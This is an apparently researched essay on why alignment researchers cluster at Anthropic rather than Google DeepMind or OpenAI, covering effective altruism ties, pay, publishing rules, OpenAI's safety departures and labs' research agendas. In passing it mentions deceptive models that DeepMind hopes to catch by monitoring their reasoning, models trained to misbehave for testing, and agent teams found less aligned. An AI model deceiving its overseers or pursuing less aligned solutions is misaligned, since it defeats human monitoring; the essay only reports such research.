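*Effective Altruism*, an AFP explainer in The Standard, reported that by 2026 Amodei was saying he was not part of effective altruism, but described his personal and professional circle as entwined with the movement. Transformer had reported earlier that year that both Amodeis had distanced themselves from it. Amodei's statement doesn't contradict his signature on the pledge to donate, because signing doesn't oblige anyone to call themselves an effective altruist. But it contrasts with Mann's 2019 post, in which the future co-founder openly adopted the label.

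The label had become a liability by then. The movement came under scrutiny after FTX collapsed, and in 2026 the Trump administration became openly hostile to it. La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026) reported that official Defense Department accounts had spread a slogan calling for Americanism instead of effective altruism. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by the president's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Amodei may have changed his mind about the movement or never felt part of it, but either way he would have had good reason to distance himself from it.

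Anthropic has kept less distance from effective altruism in its hiring. It hired Karnofsky and Carlsmith in 2025, and its recruiters registered for the movement's conference a few months later. Shultz, who dislikes the movement, suspects that some of the company's newly rich employees are effective altruists who avoid saying so, but doesn't estimate how many. If so, a count based on public profiles would miss them, and the movement's presence at Anthropic could seem to shrink even if the same people still worked there and kept recommending their friends.

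## Working conditions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2024, alignment researcher Mark Xu compared Anthropic and Google DeepMind as places to do safety research. He thought Anthropic had the stronger safety culture, which made it more pleasant for the average safety researcher. DeepMind had also only recently opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so some people may have chosen Anthropic to avoid moving. Xu raised these points to argue that too many safety researchers might be going to Anthropic.

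One person said he had heard that many nonprofit-trained alignment researchers joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence. If the rumour is true, working conditions explain less of Anthropic's recruitment than they seem to, because they only influence people who compare the two labs. For example, if 50 of 100 recruits considered only Anthropic and the other 50 split evenly between the labs, Anthropic would get 75, even though those who compared the labs had no overall preference.

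### Location

Before it opened its Bay Area team, DeepMind would have required most MATS fellows to move to do safety research there, while Anthropic was already in San Francisco.

DeepMind has kept hiring in the Bay Area since then. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (Shah, 2025) advertised jobs on Rohin Shah's team in San Francisco, Mountain View and London, and possibly New York. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) were flexible about location but expected most people to be most productive in San Francisco or London. Location could therefore help explain why people joined Anthropic in its first few years, but it only weakly explains why anyone joined in 2026. It never gave Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI, which is also in San Francisco.

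London may also have become less attractive because of a change in DeepMind's leadership. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations from Mountain View and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites DeepMind engineers who said that power was moving from London to California. Google denied this and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. If the engineers are right, safety researchers in London now work far from the people who decide what goes into Gemini.

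### Support for safety work

Shah has argued that DeepMind takes safety seriously. Its founders were interested in AGI safety in 2010, when being publicly associated with it hurt a company's prospects, and DeepMind has funded a growing AGI safety team since 2016. Google publishes a Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its most capable models. The team had to persuade many people across Google before publishing it, and Shah thought those people would have ignored the team if the company didn't care about safety. He accepted that some of them do not take AGI safety seriously, and that more urgent business can take priority over it.

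One person who replied to Xu thought that most people overestimated Anthropic's lead over DeepMind on safety, and that DeepMind had thought more about international coordination. Hassabis had supported an international AI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and DeepMind's governance team had written several pieces on how countries could cooperate. Anthropic had said very little on the subject. But the same person doubted how much Hassabis's opinions would count inside Google. That doubt has grown now that he is chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, roles reported in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google says that his role has expanded and that DeepMind will keep its research autonomy.

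Another reply came from someone who had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence the culture of both companies. They thought DeepMind was too large and complex for anyone to fix how it makes decisions. They thought Anthropic's culture wasn't good enough either, but that it might become so because enough of its leaders and staff cared about the problem. This argument gives researchers who hope to change their employer from within a reason to prefer Anthropic. It matters less to those who mainly want to produce research, since, as another participant pointed out, a published result is useful wherever it comes from. The argument from size has also weakened since 2024, because Anthropic has grown quickly.

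Researchers have since seen how DeepMind behaves under commercial pressure. In 2025 it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and took three weeks to publish a six-page safety document. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the document gave no real detail about outside testing. DeepMind defended itself in a statement. The episode is evidence about Google's priorities at a launch, but the safety team's daily work may have been fine.

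The clearest difference between the two companies came in 2026, when the Pentagon asked AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Google signed an agreement in April. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging CEO Sundar Pichai to reconsider.

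Alex Turner, one of the Bay Area safety researchers Xu had named, resigned over the deal after more than two years at DeepMind. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his campaign of several months to stop the deal. He took holiday to work on a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body, then sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who said he would not hear back for months. Google signed before anyone had given him an assessment.

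Turner also argued that the deal bears on alignment. DeepMind plans to catch deceptive models partly by monitoring their written reasoning, and he expected that a secure military data centre would, by default, have nobody trained to do this. He thought Anthropic, unlike Google, had put ethics before profit despite pressure. But he didn't join Anthropic. He wrote that he was unemployed, had not pursued jobs at rival labs, and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

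Axios reported that several employees had publicly resigned over the deal. Turner knew of only one besides himself, a director of security for Android. The deal may have put off researchers choosing a lab in the summer of 2026, but it came too late to explain why so many had already joined Anthropic.

### Bureaucracy

Xu expected safety researchers at DeepMind to spend more time on internal politics, which might make them less productive. Shah addressed this common worry in his 2025 hiring post, saying that Google's bureaucracy does sometimes block things for silly reasons and that the team then appeals to someone more senior. He called the delays annoying but said researchers can work on another project while they wait.

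Shah also roughly compared the two companies' output. DeepMind and Anthropic produced similar numbers of papers on AGI safety in 2023 and 2024, but Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team, which would mean fewer papers per person. Shah called this "a very dumb baseline" because it leaves out the quality of the papers and all unpublished work. A team that spends much of its time making its own company's models safer will look unproductive by this measure.

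Some of the difficulty at DeepMind comes from its product, Gemini. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Shah told Robert Wiblin that the model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to running quickly, and that a change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of the others. DeepMind therefore makes only a few safety changes at a time. Shah thought the same was probably true of most AI companies, so a researcher would not necessarily avoid the problem by moving to Anthropic.

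Google's hiring process is slow too. Farquhar and Shah said it usually takes at least a couple of months. Applicants have a screening interview, then about four more, and the few who pass meet individual teams. An Anthropic fellow whose mentor wants to hire them may have an easier route, and someone whose grant is about to run out might take the first good offer.

Outsiders also see bureaucracy as a weakness at Google. After John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting protein structures, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, the analyst Gil Luria said that OpenAI and Anthropic could promise researchers less bureaucracy (The Indian Express, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Jumper is not a safety researcher, and Luria was talking about the market for top AI researchers in general.

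### Computing power

One person who answered Xu guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams much more computing power per researcher than DeepMind did. Neither company publishes a figure that would confirm or refute the guess.

Even if the guess is right, the difference may not matter much. Shah said in 2025 that a shortage of computing power was not holding back any of his team's projects and that he didn't expect this to change. He estimated that adding a given percentage more people, up to 25%, would do about ten times as much good as adding the same percentage more computing power. He was recruiting at the time, so he had a reason to play down any shortage, but a team short of computing power would have had little use for more researchers.

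Ease of use may matter more than quantity. Shah conceded that small experiments take longer at Google than they did during his PhD, and that its software libraries break more often. He said this was because Google "makes everything medium hard", including work on a scale that would normally be impossible. His team uses outside tools for the early stages of small projects and has its own engineers to help with the rest. A fellow used to testing an idea in an afternoon could still find the slower pace frustrating. Shah expected other labs' systems to have some of the same problem, since any experiment that runs across many chips is complicated.

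### Freedom to publish

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can exploit machine learning systems, left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 because of DeepMind's rules on publishing. He wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that approval to publish had become considerably harder to get over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules. He blamed DeepMind's leaders and praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

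Carlini joined Google's research division straight after his PhD rather than training at a nonprofit, but his comparison of the two labs is useful because he spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers, before he decided. He concluded that Anthropic keeps its product work and its methods for training the best models private, but publishes safety research because it doesn't think safety should be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. A fellow fresh from MATS would have less bargaining power than he did.

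A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported similar complaints from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) includes an extract saying that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

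Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work that made Google's own models look weak, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. This is the most worrying claim for a safety researcher, because much safety research consists of finding such weaknesses. According to *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind defended its rules by saying that researchers learn early on what they will be able to publish, which saves wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

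The rules don't seem to have stopped DeepMind's AGI safety team from publishing. By July 2026 it had released a roadmap for AI control and a study of when training on a model's written reasoning is risky. Its members can also pursue ideas through outside researchers. In the year to February 2025, about ten members supervised some 50 of these researchers, who produced around 25 papers. Anthropic has restrictions too. Carlsmith agreed to seek approval for writing about his work there. For alignment research, the labs probably differ less than Carlini's experience in security suggests.

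### Pay and shares

In July 2026 Google advertised a research engineering job on the AGI safety team at $174,000 to $253,000 a year plus shares. Kidd's much higher guess for mid-level safety staff presumably includes shares, so the two figures don't conflict. Without a comparable offer from Anthropic, we can't tell from these figures which lab pays more.

Anthropic shares worth $200,000 at the company's early 2026 valuation of $380 billion would be worth about $1.05 million at the nearly $2 trillion expected for its listing, if it issued no new shares. Google was already one of the world's largest public companies, so its shares had far less room to grow, though employees could sell them easily. The DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan said colleagues were hurrying to join AI companies before those companies went public. Google was paying some staff large bonuses to stay.

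People who joined Anthropic in 2021 or 2022 took more risk, since they could not have known how much their shares would be worth. OpenAI also offered shares in a fast-growing private company, so such shares better explain why researchers chose Anthropic over DeepMind than why they chose it over OpenAI. The gap with Google has narrowed since Anthropic's listing, because new recruits now receive shares at a public market price.

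### Researchers who chose Google DeepMind

Some researchers have joined DeepMind instead. Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, now leads a team there. Turner interned for several summers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and was also a postdoc there. His background resembles that of a nonprofit-trained researcher, although he trained at a university. A member of the Bay Area team answered Xu by inviting readers to join, and another participant called the alignment team a great place to work.

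DeepMind has had less success keeping the people its staff train. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, the interviewer said that Nanda had mentored about 50 people and that perhaps seven of them now worked at frontier AI companies. Even if all seven had joined DeepMind, they would be only about 14% of the total. Farquhar and Shah wrote that some of the outside researchers their team had advised now work at DeepMind, and many others at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

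Shah argues for choosing DeepMind mainly because it is one of the most likely places to develop AGI, so it especially needs good safety measures. He also thinks governments pay more attention when Google does something than when a smaller company does the same. Farquhar and Shah say their team does a different kind of research from what they see at Anthropic and OpenAI. The team concentrates on future systems much more capable than today's, tries to settle factual disagreements instead of campaigning, and builds technical tools that governments and other companies could use. They admit that this focus probably made them slow to start some useful work on current models.

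This description might appeal to someone from MIRI or ARC who likes conceptual work. But Shah told Wiblin that the team increasingly needed people who would rather implement an obvious safety measure than look for the ideal one and write a paper about it. Software engineering had become more important relative to machine learning research. Fellowships mostly train people to produce papers, so DeepMind may have been looking for somewhat different recruits.

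In the same interview, Shah said DeepMind was also hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. In February 2025 he advertised jobs with a deadline at the end of that month and warned that the team would probably not hold another public hiring round that year. A fellow who preferred DeepMind but finished their project in the summer could have ended up at Anthropic simply because it had a job open.

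## What the departures from OpenAI changed

Researchers may have chosen Anthropic over OpenAI partly because OpenAI had lost many of its safety-minded staff. Location and pay explain little of that choice, because the companies are in the same city and both offered shares in a fast-growing private company. OpenAI lost many such staff in 2020–21, when some of them founded Anthropic, and again in 2024, when its Superalignment team broke up. The 2024 departures got far more publicity, but nonprofit-trained researchers were already joining Anthropic by then.

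### The founding of Anthropic

The 2020–21 departures from OpenAI helped build the nonprofits Redwood and ARC as well as Anthropic. According to someone who followed the split from outside, a large group at OpenAI had joined because they cared about safety, though their jobs varied and many worked in engineering. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders, mostly about safety, and became much less hopeful about doing safety research there once Dario Amodei left. Some followed him to Anthropic and others went to Redwood. Paul Christiano also left, and started ARC.

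Few of the people who went to Anthropic came from OpenAI's main alignment team. Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that of the team's seven members at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none were at Anthropic. After readers objected that this was misleading, Hilton added that the split was more complicated than he could explain. One reader noted that Anthropic had gained people who directed or worked alongside the team, including Daniela Amodei, who oversaw safety and policy at OpenAI, and Chris Olah, who led interpretability.

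Olah's move probably mattered most to later recruits. Hilton said that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split, and that most of Olah's former colleagues who stayed had switched to other subjects. Interpretability later became the most popular topic at MATS. By 2024, OpenAI had resumed some of this work, and Neel Nanda called the company a decent option for interpretability researchers. But Anthropic had about a three-year head start.

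OpenAI kept hiring alignment researchers after the split. Jan Leike came to lead the alignment team, and Hilton counted about 30 alignment researchers in 2022, compared with about 100 people working on capabilities. Some people in effective altruism believed, wrongly in the case of the main alignment team, that nearly all of OpenAI's safety team had gone to Anthropic. A researcher who believed this would have had a reason to consider Anthropic first.

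### The breakup of Superalignment

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and OpenAI reinstated him within days. More than 700 employees signed a letter supporting him. Gizmodo found that Leike and two other members of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, had not signed an early copy of the letter, though they may have signed later. All three had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024.

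Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there, only about 16 remained by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought people had given up one by one rather than leaving together. The table lists the best-known people who left and the other researchers Goldman named.

| Who left in 2024 | Role at OpenAI | When | Stated reason | What they did next |
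|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment researcher | Early 2024 | None reported at the time | No move to another lab reported |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | April | OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking information | Started an investment fund |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Thought OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit |
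| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-led Superalignment | May | A new project of his own | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | May | Safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" | Joined Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, took over from Leike | August | Wanted to focus on alignment and hands-on technical work | Joined Anthropic, then left for Mira Murati's start-up in February 2025 |
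| Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | Worked on AGI safety | By August | None reported by Goldman | Not reported by Goldman |
| Miles Brundage | Led a team on AI policy | October | Wanted to speak independently of the industry | Independent policy work |

Leike had the clearest complaint. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, cited earlier Fortune reporting that OpenAI had never given Superalignment the resources it had promised. Two weeks after resigning, Leike joined Anthropic to do what Lazzaro called basically the same job. His new team would study how people can supervise models that know more than they do, how a weaker model can help train a stronger one, and how to automate alignment research.

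He told OpenAI's remaining staff that they could change the company's culture and that he was counting on them (Fortune, 2024). He did not urge them to follow him.

Schulman joined Anthropic for a different reason. He told colleagues that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves ChatGPT maker for rival Anthropic*. Futurism quoted him as saying that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area" and that his decision was personal. He left Anthropic after about six months. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reported that he was joining a company run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

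Brundage stayed at OpenAI until October. His team's job was to work out policies to help both the company and society, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). He could presumably have found similar work at Anthropic, but PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that he wanted to be independent of all AI companies.

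OpenAI denied that it had neglected safety. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems, and that debate about the risks was crucial. OpenAI had also set up a committee to advise on safety and security, and had appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Kokotajlo himself said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects.

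### The dispute over non-disparagement agreements

The reasons in the table are probably incomplete, because OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Staff who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and, according to The Decoder, said he had given up money equal to at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still could not speak freely, because he had signed a separate confidentiality agreement when OpenAI hired him.

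OpenAI did not deny that the clauses existed. It said it had never cancelled the shares of anyone who refused to sign, according to The Decoder. This doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's account, since he had to decide about signing without knowing whether OpenAI would carry out the threat. OpenAI dropped the clauses from its exit paperwork later that month.

The dispute gives researchers less reason to prefer Anthropic than it might seem to, because Anthropic had also asked some departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Like OpenAI, it dropped the practice in 2024. Nobody has reported that Anthropic threatened to take back shares, which would be an important difference. But a researcher who wanted to be free to criticise a former employer would have had to ask both companies about their terms.

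The agreements also make it harder to learn why people left. An employee who signed and said nothing may have agreed with Leike, or may have wanted another job. Schulman's praise for OpenAI's leaders is similarly hard to interpret, though he had no obvious need to be so complimentary.

### Leavers who joined Anthropic directly

At least two of the 14 people in the table went to Anthropic, and the total would be nine if the seven researchers grouped in one row did too. The higher figure seems more plausible, because 21 of the 30 experienced safety researchers on the earlier list of Anthropic's staff had come from safety work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

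Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff left. Sutskever, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner did not go to Anthropic, so if all three were among the 14, at most 11 could have gone straight there by August 2024. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff in 2025. Eleven people would be more than a quarter of that team, a large gain from one competitor in a single year.

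Most of the researchers who left OpenAI do not seem to have been nonprofit-trained. Leike had worked at DeepMind, and Schulman had been at OpenAI since he co-founded it. Kokotajlo had worked at nonprofits, but he did not join Anthropic. A few lesser-known researchers may have had nonprofit experience, but no one has published a count.

Researchers without nonprofit training who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would lower the disproportion ratio, because they raise Anthropic's share of safety jobs. Suppose the three labs have 100 safety jobs, 40 of them at Anthropic, and Anthropic has 60% of the nonprofit-trained hires. The ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. If ten such researchers then move from OpenAI to Anthropic and OpenAI does not replace them, Anthropic has 50 of the 100 jobs and the ratio falls to 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2. Anthropic's share of nonprofit-trained hires would look less unusual, even though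 it is still 60%.

### Hiring managers and mentors who moved

Leike's move could also have affected nonprofit-trained researchers because he became a manager at Anthropic. By late 2024 he was co-leading its Alignment Science team, according to PC Gamer, and the team later grew quickly. It might have grown as quickly under someone else. But fellows who wanted to work on the Superalignment agenda now had a reason to apply to Anthropic, and Leike, who had led that work at OpenAI, could help choose among them.

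There is less evidence that OpenAI lost mentors who had been training fellows. None of the 14 people in the table was among the 23 mentors MATS named for its winter 2023–24 programme, and none mentored in summer 2023. Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, who both worked at OpenAI, took part in the winter 2022–23 programme, but neither took on fellows after the initial training phase. OpenAI therefore provided little of the mentorship that leads to jobs at other labs, even before its safety staff began to leave.

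Some of the people who left could have become mentors at Anthropic, but only four of the 13 Anthropic mentors in MATS's summer 2026 stream had worked at either of the other two labs. The first wave probably did more to help Anthropic recruit fellows, since it included the company's founders and the head of its interpretability research.

### Whether researchers came to trust OpenAI less

Hilton's change of mind is good evidence that trust in OpenAI fell among people who knew it well. In a 2022 post, written while he worked there, he called OpenAI a great place to work on reducing existential risk. He thought its leaders cared about the problem and would welcome talented researchers who wanted to start new alignment projects. Altman and Murati had read a draft of the post. In March 2026 Hilton added a note saying that many of its claims were no longer true and that he no longer held many of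 its opinions. He warned that OpenAI and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements.

In 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, made a similar accusation, saying that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when OpenAI reinstated Altman, replied that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", as Lazzaro reported. Both accounts draw on direct dealings with Altman but cover different periods, so both could be accurate.

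For alignment researchers, Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing may have mattered as much as the argument over Altman. He told Goldman that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. A fellow who hoped to keep publishing would have had reason to worry about this, whatever they thought of the board.

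After Leike and Sutskever resigned, one participant in an effective altruism discussion suspected that Altman had never cared much about safety, but thought that Anthropic's Amodeis did. Another worried that OpenAI had lost the people who would have raised concerns in a crisis. Lazzaro argued that a company's commitment to safety might become a factor in recruiting, and that Anthropic had benefited most so far, though her main evidence was Leike's move there.

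These people may not have been choosing a job. OpenAI has not published how many former fellows applied for its safety jobs before and after May 2024, or the share who accepted offers, so the departures' effect on recruitment can't be measured. A fall in applications to OpenAI alone would suggest that the departures had put people off, but if applications to Google DeepMind also fell, Anthropic's faster hiring would be a more likely explanation.

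Losing trust in OpenAI could also encourage some people to apply there. If half of a lab's safety researchers leave, each new one may have more influence, and safety work is arguably more useful at a company that badly needs to improve it.

### What MATS fellows wanted before Leike resigned

The careers fair survey from MATS's winter 2023–24 programme can help to test whether the departures caused fellows' interest in Anthropic. MATS ran the survey during the programme, which lasted from January 8 to March 15, 2024, and published the result days before Leike resigned. The 23 fellows who replied did not know that Superalignment would break up or that OpenAI had been asking leavers to sign non-disparagement agreements, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were already their three most popular organisations.

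Akash, the commenter who questioned fellows' interest in labs, listed Anthropic first, DeepMind second and OpenAI third. That may have been their order in the results, or he may not have been ranking them. Even a clear lead for Anthropic should be treated with caution. If 18 of the 23 fellows had chosen Anthropic and 15 had chosen OpenAI, for example, the gap would be only three people, and the other 40 fellows in the programme could easily have reversed it.

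Fellows could also choose several organisations to invite to the fair, so someone who voted for all three labs expressed no preference among them. A fellow might have wanted to question OpenAI's staff about the board crisis without intending to apply. The result is better evidence of interest in all three labs than of a preference for Anthropic.

The survey came after the board crisis of November 2023, which could already have damaged OpenAI's reputation. But MATS had held a similar fair in the summer of 2023 and reported much the same interest in each type of organisation, apart from government institutes that did not yet exist in the summer. The crisis therefore doesn't seem to have changed how much fellows wanted to meet labs in general, though it might have changed which lab they preferred. The results for individual labs are hard to compare because MATS left DeepMind out in the summer,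 when it knew of no DeepMind staff in Berkeley.

Anthropic was attracting at least some nonprofit-trained researchers before OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up. Evan Hubinger had moved there from MIRI by the summer of 2023.

So the events of 2024 can't have created Anthropic's appeal, but they may have increased it. The 2020–21 departures are a more plausible original cause, since Anthropic wouldn't have existed without them. Repeating the careers fair survey in the summer of 2024, with the same options and fellows with similar interests, would have helped to show how much the later departures added. If OpenAI had lost half its votes while Anthropic and DeepMind kept theirs, a loss of trust in OpenAI would be the obvious explanation.

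### Moves in both directions by 2026

Leike was still drawing people from OpenAI in early 2026, when Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team to work under him. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that she had set up OpenAI's Model Policy research team during three years at the company, and had worked on GPT-4 and GPT-5. In her last year there, she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness. She was another experienced researcher moving between labs, so her case adds little evidence about recruitment from nonprofits.

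Dylan Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction, leaving an AGI safety job at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, according to TechYes' *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that the risks of AI included "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was little time to deal with them. OpenAI offered him responsibility for the problem across the whole company, which may explain why he left Anthropic despite these concerns.

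OpenAI lost more senior staff that summer. Chang (2026) noted in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former employees had already moved to Anthropic. But the reasons for the latest exits were mixed. Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) linked the departure of Safety Systems head Johannes Heidecke to a reorganisation rather than any stated disagreement over safety. Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, said he had no single reason for leaving and could now pursue OpenAI's mission from outside a frontier lab. Chloe Bakalar, the company's only dedicated ethicist, left without a public announcement.

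OpenAI has responded to criticism of these changes by saying that safety work continues in other teams. It said that several teams deal with ethics, and Data Phoenix reported that it called the closure of Mission Alignment a routine reorganisation and said the team's staff had moved to similar work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* asked who inside the company could now object to a launch, but also warned against treating the exits as connected without evidence. None of the three leaders announced a move to Anthropic when they left, so their exits did not obviously help Anthropic recruit.

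Moving to Anthropic did not settle everyone's doubts. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, objected to both companies. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates his public resignation from Anthropic to September 9.

Some nonprofit-trained researchers have chosen OpenAI. Kokotajlo joined in 2022, after the first wave, and told Goldman that he did not regret joining, because he had learned useful things and probably made a positive difference. He did regret staying as long as he did. MATS has named OpenAI among its alumni's employers but has not said how many went there. It would be especially useful to know why those who joined after May 2024 did so, since they had already heard the criticism.

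## What the concentration means for research agendas

Researchers who change employers often take their projects with them, so a lab that hires many alignment researchers can end up leading whole agendas. Other labs may then have to rely on what it publishes. But the three labs' published work overlaps a good deal, and the main agendas that researchers brought to Anthropic also continued elsewhere. People in the field still disagree about whether some of Anthropic's safety researchers would do more good at another company.

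### What the three safety teams work on

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, assigned one topic to each of 80 safety papers that the three labs published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted a paper if it appeared on a lab's website or its first author worked there. The table lists six of their topics alongside later work.

| Topic | Papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Later work at the three labs |
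|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback, including oversight of systems that people struggle to judge | 31 | Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind; supervision by weaker models at Anthropic |
| Interpretability | 19 | Teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Anthropic's work on jailbreaks |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Tests for sabotage at Google DeepMind; automated audits at Anthropic; a broad suite of tests at OpenAI |
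| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | A roadmap for AI control at Google DeepMind |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | A study of teams of AI agents at Anthropic |

The other 11 papers dealt with honesty, power-seeking, removing dangerous abilities from models, designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can test safety methods on them.

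Interpretability was the clearest speciality of any one lab. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 papers on the subject, but elsewhere they give the total as 19, so Anthropic's share was about two thirds. They suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this more than commercial incentives do. Their numbers are small and exclude unpublished work. Arthur Conmy looked through the papers in his own field and assumed, in a comment on Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, that all the data were fairly noisy.

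Delaney and colleagues also tried to predict which topics the labs would neglect. They expected labs to favour research that helps their reputation, satisfies regulators or makes their products more useful. Training on human feedback makes products much more useful, because it turns a program that predicts text into an assistant that responds to what the user meant. Delaney and colleagues thought labs had much weaker incentives to work on model organisms, safe designs and interactions between AI systems. They were a little too pessimistic about interactions, since in 2026 Anthropic published a study which found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

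In a more recent collection of about 2,300 safety papers, Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Anthropic's 22% share of these appearances is well below even the lower estimates of its share of the three labs' safety staff.

Much of this gap could come from where the labs publish. Anthropic puts a lot of research on its own websites. When Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, a large public index of research, for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they found none of Anthropic's papers and had to collect its work separately. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts research on every subject, drawing on 86 blog posts from Anthropic and 59 from OpenAI, but on 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Counting only formal papers will therefore probably underestimate Anthropic's research output.

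OpenAI's strengths are harder to see from these counts. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July because it runs a broad set of evaluations and works with various outside testers.

All three labs have published little about what happens after people start using their models. Strauss and colleagues collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, they found about eight company papers on misinformation, six on behavioural risks such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion, and none on addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they may have missed some relevant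 work.

Strauss and colleagues blame this gap on commercial incentives and a tradition focused on existential risk. Many nonprofit-trained researchers come from that tradition. If this explanation is right, moving some of them from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google DeepMind would not fill the gap, because they would probably work on similar subjects there.

### Agendas that moved to Anthropic

Chris Olah brought interpretability research to Anthropic from OpenAI. In a 2024 paper, Anthropic researchers found the parts of a language model's computations that represent ideas such as deception, unsafe code and power-seeking, and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those parts. They acknowledged that they had shown only that the method might plausibly help with safety.

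Interpretability was an Anthropic speciality only briefly. Neel Nanda's team works on it at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI returned to it after a gap. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve these methods without using the largest models, so universities can contribute too. People elsewhere could also build on what Olah's team published.

Jan Leike brought two ideas from OpenAI in 2024: supervising a strong model with a weaker one, and automating alignment research. The first is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

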